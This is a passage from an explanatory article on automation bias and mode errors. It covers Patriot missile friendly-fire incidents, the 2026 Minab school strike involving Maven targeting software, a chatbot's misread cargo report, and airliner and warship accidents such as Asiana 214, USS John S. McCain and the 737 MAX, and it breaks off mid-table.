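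Hawley gives a different account of the order, in which the tactical director at the battalion's command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the units should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot what it implied. The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, because an operator would have had to approve the shot. The order was therefore a mode error, an action that is right in one mode of a system but wrong in the mode the system is in.

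The two accounts also differ on other points.

| Point | Central Command, as The Washington Post reports | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| The track | Operators mistook the Hornet for a missile | Radar interference produced a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the Hornet |
| The launch | The command centre ordered two missiles | The director ordered launchers to ready, and the automatic mode did the rest |
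| Discipline | No action was warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch |

The disagreement about discipline may only mean that the Army did not act on its board's recommendation. Central Command may also have treated the order to make launchers ready as an order to fire, since it had that effect. The disagreement about the track is harder to resolve. Hawley himself earlier wrote, in the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), that the Patriot misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. But a false track would explain how anyone could mistake an aeroplane's radar profile for that of a much faster missile, which The Washington Post points out Central Command's summary does not explain.

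On either account, the operators had less confirmation than they thought. The two reports came from batteries of the same type, so their errors may not have been independent. The command centre had also entered the track as a missile based on one battery's report.

The Army's board believed that someone could still have aborted the missile in flight, because by then there was enough evidence that the target was wrong. Hawley calls this hindsight. Central Command's summary does not include how long the director had, though the reports that built up everyone's confidence arrived seconds apart.

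The standby order shows how a safeguard can fail when it is added to automation without changing the automation. Commanders wanted a person to decide on each shot, but the order only gave them a switch that permitted firing, and an ordinary phrase for getting ready was enough to get it switched on. The Army later gave the Patriot a Weapon Safe feature, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement.

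### Crews trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, considered the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

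However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. This imbalance creates a base-rate problem. The two mistaken engagements amount to only one in about 20,500 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units. With the same nine missiles, reducing that share to 1 percent would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. Sorties are a rough measure of exposure, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could be fatal.

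The board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

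Hawley traces this mismatch to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer at the Patriot's main contractor told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly airliners or fighters fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot covers lower airspace, where identification is much harder.

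The Army seems to have recognised the problem at first. When it introduced the Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army came home too confident in the system, then cut crew training and assigned less experienced operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that partly supports him. In it, the Army acknowledged that the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied".

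In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated and reported two main causes. One was what it called "undisciplined automation", in which engineers had automated everything they could and left the operator to monitor the result. The other was automation bias among the crews, though the team was careful not to blame them too much because they had done what the Army taught them. The Army's own board of inquiry also criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking.

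Hawley knows the system unusually well but is not a neutral witness, because the shootdowns vindicated the warning against relying on the automatic mode that he gave in a 1992 working paper. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, so that finding is fairly secure. How much the training contributed to the shootdowns is less certain. Nobody has shown what a more sceptical crew would have done in the Tornado case, given the same symbol, no transponder reply and a minute to decide. According to the RAF inquiry, a working transponder would certainly have prevented that shootdown, whatever the crew believed about their software.

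Reducing reliance on the system also carried risks. After the Hornet shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) criticise how the Army used automation but conclude that modern air defence is too complex and too fast to manage without it.

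### The school in Minab, February 2026

In the American strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, by contrast, the hurried final decisions were based on an error that was several years old.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The fullest account of the cause is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

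The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, and the listing remained unchanged.

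The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture taken in 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The military's images may have been older than reported, or those who examined them may not have recognised a school. In the second case, the mistake was partly one of interpretation, and newer images might not have prevented it.

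In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left planners less time to settle the more than 1,000 targets for the first day. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended first-day targets. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

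A longer target list will contain more errors on average, even if the database behind it is equally accurate. If one record in 200 were out of date, a list of 50 targets would have about a 22 percent chance of containing at least one outdated record, while a list of 1,000 would contain five on average. Reviewers would also have 20 times as many records to check.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who might have done some of this checking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of its units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. If a careful review takes an hour, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, but one person would need about six months. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning.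 Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about Minab.

### Software, data or people

The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's artificial intelligence and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. If their account is right, the staff's behaviour resembles the complacency in the experiments, but Skitka's students relied on an aid that usually announced the events they were watching for, while the staff may have relied on a check that Maven was not doing at all.

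Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

There is a good case for blaming the data and the people who managed them. An analyst had seen the changes, but the organisation had no reliable way to add that observation to the record planners used. Staff using paper files and the same database entry could have made the same mistake. People also chose the timetable, left out the civilian-harm team and approved the target. United Nations investigators likewise held the United States responsible for checking what it attacked. They concluded that it had not done everything feasible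 to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon has declined to comment on the UN report.

The software is still relevant. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and these have already caught some anomalies. Palantir may have had no duty to provide such a check before the strike, but its later work suggests that one was technically possible. The anomalies also suggest that people had overlooked faults in other records.

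A target list produced by Maven may also look more thoroughly checked than it is. Staff who know that the software combines many sources could reasonably assume that it has compared them with one another. In this case, the useful remark was in a system outside the main database, and nothing in the officials' account suggests that Maven had access to it. More sources would have helped only if one of them contained that remark or a recent image, and someone or something compared it with the old classification.

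The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said in October that it was still under way. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed the final phase for months. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon described the work as unfinished.

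Casualty figures also differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the public prosecutor in Minab, who in April announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168, and Sputnik gives more than 170. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school.

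### A chatbot's reading of a ship's cargo

CNN's sources described a different kind of error from the spring of 2026, in which a chatbot misread what a Chinese ship was carrying. AI then put the misreading into the format of a standard intelligence report, and the mistake was discovered only shortly before a planned boarding operation.

Changing the format to that of a standard report may have been the more dangerous step, because it made the chatbot's answer look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. An officer will read such a report with the trust that analysts' work has normally earned. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, just as a Patriot operator knows that software chose a missile symbol.

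Automation bias may therefore describe only part of what happened. Anyone who passed on the chatbot's answer without checking the cargo was relying on the machine, but readers who did not know that AI had written the report were relying on their colleagues. Warning those readers about chatbots' weaknesses would not have helped much, though a label showing where the claim came from might have.

CNN's account comes from unnamed sources and does not establish how much anyone relied on the report before the operation. But it suggests that a later check can stop such an error if there is time. Preparing for the boarding gave people time to check, which the Patriot crews did not have.

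### Automation bias and bad data

The cases differ in where the error began and in how easily someone could have found it.

| Case | Where the error began | Contrary evidence | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Broad criteria in the Patriot's software | The aircraft's next change of path | About a minute |
| Hornet | A false or misclassified missile track | Enough to abort after launch, in the view of an Army board | Unknown, but reports came seconds apart |
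| Minab | An uncorrected entry in a database | Satellite images from 2017 and 2018, and an analyst's note from 2019 | Years to correct the entry, but a compressed schedule for the final list |
| Chinese ship | A chatbot's reading of the cargo | Unknown, though someone discovered the mistake | Enough to catch the mistake before the boarding |

The crew in the Tornado case probably would not have made the same error without the automation, because the wrong label came from the software's own criteria. Their only good way to check the label was to wait, and they had been trained not to wait. The decision to rely heavily on the machine was largely the Army's. Automation bias is therefore a fairer description of how the Army had taught crews to work than of a failure by these operators, who could not have carried out the independent search that the definition assumes.

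Whether the Hornet case shows bias depends on which account is correct. If Central Command is right, several people accepted a missile track because other people and machines seemed to agree with it, and then chose to fire. If Hawley is right, the director never decided to fire. Hawley still considers over-trust a cause, because it led the Army to use automatic mode so freely, but in his account the final mistake was misjudging what the system would do next, which a crew could do even if it distrusted every track on the screen.

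Minab is the clearest case of automation passing on bad data faster. The false classification existed before anyone put it into Maven, and the same planners could have accepted it from a printed list. Automation may have made the result more likely by letting a small staff process many more targets in the time available. The reported expectation that Maven would catch old information also points to complacency.

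The reporting cannot show how much each cause contributed. Bloomberg's sources do not say whether the staff who expected Maven to flag old data handled the Minab site, whether the screen displayed the age of the images, or how long anyone spent on the target. The sources also have reasons to emphasise particular causes. Military officials may prefer an explanation that includes the software, and Palantir has a commercial interest in one that does not.

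There is also no figure for the attack on Iran comparable to the Patriot's 41,000 sorties. Outsiders do not know how many of the targets came from outdated records, or how many bad targets reviewers removed before the attack, with or without Maven's help. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether Maven's users made more mistakes per target than earlier planners, or made mistakes at the same rate on a much longer list. The Pentagon could answer part of this question by checking a random sample of the other first-day targets, including those where nothing visibly went wrong, against recent images.

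## How operators misread what an automated system is doing

In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the Patriot director gave an order that would have been safe if the system had been in a different mode. His mistake had little to do with the missile track on his screen. Investigators know more about such errors in airliners, whose recorders store the control settings second by second.

### Modes and why they multiply

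A system's mode determines how it responds to the operator's actions. On the Airbus A320, pilots set a descent with a single knob, which selects an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. Early A320s displayed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". At approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet a minute. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators thought it most likely that the crew had either confused the two modes or entered the wrong value.

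Designers add modes because no single behaviour suits a whole flight. In a climb, the engines usually run at a fixed high thrust, and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. On final approach, the autopilot has to use the nose to keep the aircraft on the path to the runway, so the autothrottle controls the speed by moving the thrust levers.

Albright's *Case Study* reproduces an official description of the Boeing 777's autothrottle, which has five modes. In speed mode, it moves the thrust levers to keep a selected speed. In thrust mode, it sets the thrust needed for a climb or descent. Another mode sets the thrust to a limit, and another sets it to idle. In hold mode, the autothrottle cuts power to its own motors and leaves the levers where they are. The autopilot has separate modes for pitch and for roll. Combining the five autothrottle modes with just two pitch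 modes and two roll modes would give 20 combinations. The system rules some out, but pilots have to know which, because selecting a pitch mode can also change the autothrottle mode.

A mode can also change without anyone selecting it at that moment. Pilots can arm a mode in advance, and it takes effect when the aircraft meets some condition, such as reaching the radio beam that leads to the runway. An action with another purpose, such as pulling back a thrust lever, can also change the mode. A fault can do the same. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors.

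An operator who misses such a change may then make a mode error. The first sign is often an automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected.

### The studies of Sarter and Woods

In 1989, Earl Wiener reported that about 55 percent of the Boeing 757 pilots he surveyed were still surprised by the automation after more than a year on the aircraft. To learn what the surprises were, Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected descriptions from 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and watched crews learning to fly it. Their study, published in 1992, found that many of the problems concerned the modes that control climb and descent.

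They used these reports to design an experiment, published in 1994, in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated 737-300. The flight included events and questions to expose gaps in their knowledge. In one event, the pilots had to abandon a take-off at about 40 knots with the autothrottle engaged. At that speed the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers, so they may move forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Most of the pilots did not disconnect it. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but unusual ones that left little time showed that their understanding was incomplete.

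The 737-300 was an early design, and better automation might have removed the problem. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the more advanced A320. They collected accounts of surprises from 167 A320 pilots for a 1997 article, and in 2000 they reported a study of 18 pilots in a full simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Because the A320's automation did more on its own, there were more occasions when pilots could fail to stop an unwanted action or intervene too late.

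In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic readings, such as speed and height, much more than at the displays that showed the mode. They often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and some who looked at the mode display did not understand what it meant for the aircraft.

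These studies show that experienced pilots misunderstand and overlook modes, but not how often this happens on an ordinary flight. The researchers asked surveyed pilots to report surprises and designed the simulated flights to provoke them. Most surprises end harmlessly because the pilot notices the change in speed or altitude and corrects it.

Pilots learn much of what they know about the automatic flight system after their formal training. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the system until they had flown the line for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of what they knew about it came from those flights.

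### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people on board hit the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The weather was good, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service.

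The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 in that aircraft outside the simulator. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a first officer watched from a third seat.

The approach began to go wrong about 14 nautical miles out, when a controller told the crew to keep to 180 knots until they were 5 miles from the airport. The trainee selected the lower speed while the autopilot was in "flight level change" mode, in which it controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. The autopilot raised the nose to slow down, so the aircraft descended at only about 300 feet a minute and drifted above the correct path. The trainee then changed to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, but chose rates that were too low. At 5 miles the aircraft was flying at 174 knots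 and was still about 400 feet too high.

By then the trainee had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. He wanted to descend faster, so he selected flight level change again. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said the trainee had apparently forgotten the altitude he had set less than a minute earlier. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the system began a climb to 3,000. The autopilot raised the nose, and the autothrottle went into thrust mode and pushed the levers forward.

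The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers put the autothrottle into hold mode, and from then on nothing was controlling the speed automatically. None of the three men noticed the word "HOLD", which appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays with a green box around it for the first ten seconds.

| Local time | Height | Speed | Event |
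|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | about 1,550 ft | 172 knots | The trainee selects flight level change, and the system begins to climb |
| 11:26:33 | about 1,400 ft | about 167 knots | The levers reach idle, and the autothrottle changes to hold |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | The aircraft slows to the selected approach speed, with the engines still at idle |
| 11:27:24 | 331 ft | 130 knots | The speed is now below the 132-knot reference speed for landing |
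| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Four red lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | A caution chime sounds |
| 11:27:43 | about 90 ft | about 110 knots | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:47 | about 39 ft | 103 knots | The speed reaches its minimum, with the stall warning active |
| 11:27:50 | Seawall | 106 knots | Impact |

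For the first 42 seconds after the change to hold, the aircraft behaved as the crew expected, because they wanted to slow down and the autothrottle would also have kept the engines at idle in speed mode. The two modes gave different results only from 11:27:15, when the speed reached 137 knots and kept falling. The NTSB found that the crew could probably have avoided hitting the ground if they had begun to climb away 11 seconds before the impact. They therefore had about 24 seconds to notice that the speed was wrong and act on it.

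The crew were busy for much of that time asking for permission to land, completing a checklist and correcting the descent. Bramble said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the trainee at least 24. Both paid less attention to the speed display because they believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The NTSB believed fatigue also contributed. It noted that the crew should in any case have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, because the descent was too steep and the thrust too low, although crews continue about 97 percent of such approaches.

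The trainee told investigators he expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed whenever it was on, and to resume doing so once he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add full power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, like a protection on the Airbus he had flown before. The 777 could automatically engage the autothrottle at low speed, but not in hold mode.

Some of Asiana's instructors were no better informed. Investigators described a similar sequence of actions to four of the airline's training captains. One predicted that the autothrottle would stay in speed mode, and another did not know. The other two, who had both flown with the trainee, correctly said it would change to hold mode. An outside instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the simulator since 2006 said he had learned only in 2012 that hold mode gave no protection against low speed.

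The crew nearly saved the flight through an unofficial habit. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both flight directors off would have put the autothrottle back into speed mode. Asiana's pilots customarily turned both off during a visual approach and then turned one back on, but this time the instructor turned off only the trainee's. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the 777's manuals did not mention the practice, so the crew had no reason to think that turning off the second flight director would affect their speed.

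Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but it also blamed the design. KQED reported that the airline argued the autothrottle should have maintained a proper speed even after the pilot put it in hold, and that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. One argument for hold mode is that pilots sometimes need to set the thrust by hand without the autothrottle moving the levers back, but this does not explain why the low-speed protection had to stop working at the same time.

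### USS John S. McCain

The crew of an American destroyer made a similar mistake about which console was in control. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was handling both steering and throttles, and the captain ordered the lee helmsman at the next console to take over the throttles. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the watch team accidentally transferred the steering as well. They also unlinked the throttles, so each propeller had to be set separately.

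The helmsman could not steer and reported that the ship had lost steering. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints the NTSB's finding that nothing was wrong with the steering system. Control had moved to a console a few feet away. The ship needed some right rudder to stay on course, and nobody was applying it, so the ship began turning left towards the tanker.

The captain's team ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman reduced only the left throttle, probably without realising that the two were no longer linked, and the faster right propeller turned the ship further left. Nobody was watching him carry out the order. Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) reports the Navy's finding that the crew transferred steering between consoles five times before the collision, and that control of the two propellers ended up on different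 consoles. Sailors in the compartment near the rudders also tried to take over, and briefly turned the rudders the wrong way. The ships collided at 05:24, killing ten of the destroyer's sailors and injuring 48.

The crew were trying to repair a failure that had not happened. Each transfer also changed the arrangement they needed to understand, which made the problem harder to diagnose. The NTSB concluded that pressing an emergency override button would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, but no one on the bridge did so.

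The accidental transfer was possible because the crew were steering in "backup manual" mode, which let one console take control from another without the agreement of the sailor at the second console. The mode removed a check on the operators' own mistakes, although an operator might expect a manual mode to be safer because the computer does less.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Asiana crew misread a mode that the manuals described and the displays showed, but the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 had no description or display of the automated function involved in their accident. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, less than 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

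The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that Hollnagel and Dekker discuss, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Flight 610, the left sensor was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees higher than the right one.

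MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but if the sensor still read too high, MCAS began again five seconds after they released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from driving the nose down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard, so a response that pilots might have relied on no longer worked. The captain countered the movement more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

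The faulty sensor also set off other alerts. The captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and messages warned that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and heights. The crew therefore appeared to have several problems, and none of the alerts mentioned the stabiliser or MCAS. An alert for mismatched readings from the two angle sensors might have pointed towards the cause, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

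In 2019, the NTSB reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the accompanying alerts. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond correctly within a few seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

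Some evidence favours Boeing. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, turned off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. They had not been told about MCAS either. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and it still took them several minutes to find this solution. Their success shows that the right response was possible, but does not establish that Boeing could count on crews to find it.

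Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By then Boeing and the American regulator had warned airlines about the fault and told pilots to turn off the motor that moves the stabiliser. When a sensor failed, the Ethiopian crew did so. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the stabiliser too hard to move by hand. The crew turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

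Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but wanted the cause to include the crew's management of thrust and inadequate use of the electric controls. The two positions are compatible, because the pilots could have reduced thrust, but Boeing's software had created an emergency in which it was easy to forget to do so.

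### Human error, training and design

The term "human error" fits some of these actions better than others. By any ordinary definition, the Asiana trainee erred when he selected a mode that did the opposite of what he wanted, as did the sailor on the McCain who sent steering to the wrong console. It is harder to find an equivalent mistake at the start of the Lion Air emergency. The pilots had not selected anything that activated MCAS, so their automation surprise did not follow from a mode error.

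Even where operators made mistakes, investigators described the cause differently. For Asiana, the NTSB put the crew's actions in the probable cause and listed the complexity of the automation, and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. For the McCain, it gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The difference reflects how far back the NTSB chose to trace the cause, not better performance by the sailors, who had also made errors.

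One way to tell a training problem from a design problem is to ask whether well-trained people make the same mistake. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, applied this test to the Asiana crash in a partial dissent. He described an experienced Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot, with 500 hours in the 777, who was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787's autothrottle, which is similar to the 777's, did not maintain speed in hold mode. An Asiana ground instructor had seen the same thing three times and called it an "anomaly", though the system was working as designed. The head of 777 training at a very large airline also told Sumwalt that pilots had not understood this behaviour well.

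These examples are a small and selective sample, but they make it unlikely that only one trainee misunderstood the system. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals after the test pilot complained. Sumwalt wrote that nothing was done for the 777, although the simulator instructor had learned of the problem from a 2012 update to that aircraft's manual. Whichever account is right, the trainee had not been made aware of the problem.

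Training could have prevented other parts of the Asiana accident. The trainee had never flown a visual approach without slope guidance in a real 777, and Asiana has since added long approaches of this kind to its training. With more practice, he might have reached the 5-mile point at the right height and not needed to change modes. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB thought more manual flying would probably have helped him recognise the falling speed. The airline also required crews to announce mode selections. This crew did not, and the announcements might have alerted the instructor.

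Teaching the trainee about hold mode would have corrected his belief, but he might still have missed the change. The NTSB cited research showing that pilots often miss mode changes on their displays, especially unexpected ones. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, partly blamed the designers. WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) quotes him as saying that they had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" in trying to make up for unreliable people.

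Training played a larger part in the McCain accident. Transferring steering was a basic task, but the ship's written procedures did not explain how to do it, and the NTSB found that training had not ensured that the crew could. Several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. A crew that had rehearsed the transfer and the emergency override would probably have recovered in time. However, the NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. Even a well-drilled sailor, if tired, could fail to notice that two throttles had become unlinked.

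Training could have helped the Lion Air pilots least, because the manuals left out the software and nobody could teach them about it. They could have practised the general procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, but they would still have had to recognise the problem among misleading alerts. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the software and turned off the right switches, but this could not save them once the aircraft was flying too fast to trim by hand.

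## Why taking back control is hard: lost awareness and lost skill

The pilots of the 737 MAX had to counteract software that was still running. More often, the automation stops, and the operator must do by hand a task that they were only supervising a moment earlier. People who take over like this tend to perform worse than people who were doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

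### The steps of a takeover

If an autopilot disconnects in cruise, the pilot first has to notice. This is often easy because most autopilots sound a warning when they disconnect. It is harder if the automation fails without an alarm and the pilot has stopped checking it.

The pilot then has to work out what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, distinguishes awareness of the automation from awareness of the system it controls. For example, the pilot needs to know both whether the autothrottle is still on and whether the aircraft is climbing. Someone who has been flying by hand already knows most of this, because every movement of the controls depended on it. The plant operators Bainbridge described gave themselves at least a quarter of an hour before a shift to understand the state of the plant, while a pilot may have less than a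 minute.

Choosing a response takes knowledge that the pilot may not have used for years. A checklist or an automated adviser can help, but Bainbridge argued that people who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves. Following advice also gives people no practice in working out the sequence.

Finally, the pilot has to fly, and their manual skills may have faded from disuse. The aircraft may also be harder to fly, since pilots tend to have to take over from automation when conditions are bad. Endsley gives the example of a USAir Boeing 737 that crashed during take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport in 1989. The crew had accidentally disarmed the autothrottle and could not control the aircraft with its rudder out of trim.

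A mistake in an early step can make later steps useless. For example, a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is flying too fast may skillfully raise the nose to slow it down.

### How automation reduces awareness

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was on them, what it meant and what was about to happen. The answers show what the operator would have known if the automation had failed at that moment.

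Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the link between awareness and recovery in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. Depending on the condition, the system gave no help, recommended an option, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided alone. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

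Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when people kept some control over the decisions. People using automation had generally seen the relevant information but understood its meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If they are right, telling operators to watch more carefully would only partly solve the problem, because they would still be receiving information passively.

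The experiment does not prove that low awareness caused the delay, since the automation could have lowered awareness and slowed the response separately. It also involved only one task, whereas a pilot or an air defence officer usually has several.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides some indirect support from a simulated weapons task. Participants acted as pilots and worked manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking errors, but participants responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This suggests that making the final decision kept them more alert, though the study did not measure how well they would have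 taken over after a failure.

### The trade-off as automation increases

Onnasch and colleagues, whose meta-analysis found that automation tends to reduce workload in routine use, also examined what happens when automation fails. For each of the 18 experiments, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, treating two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

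| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
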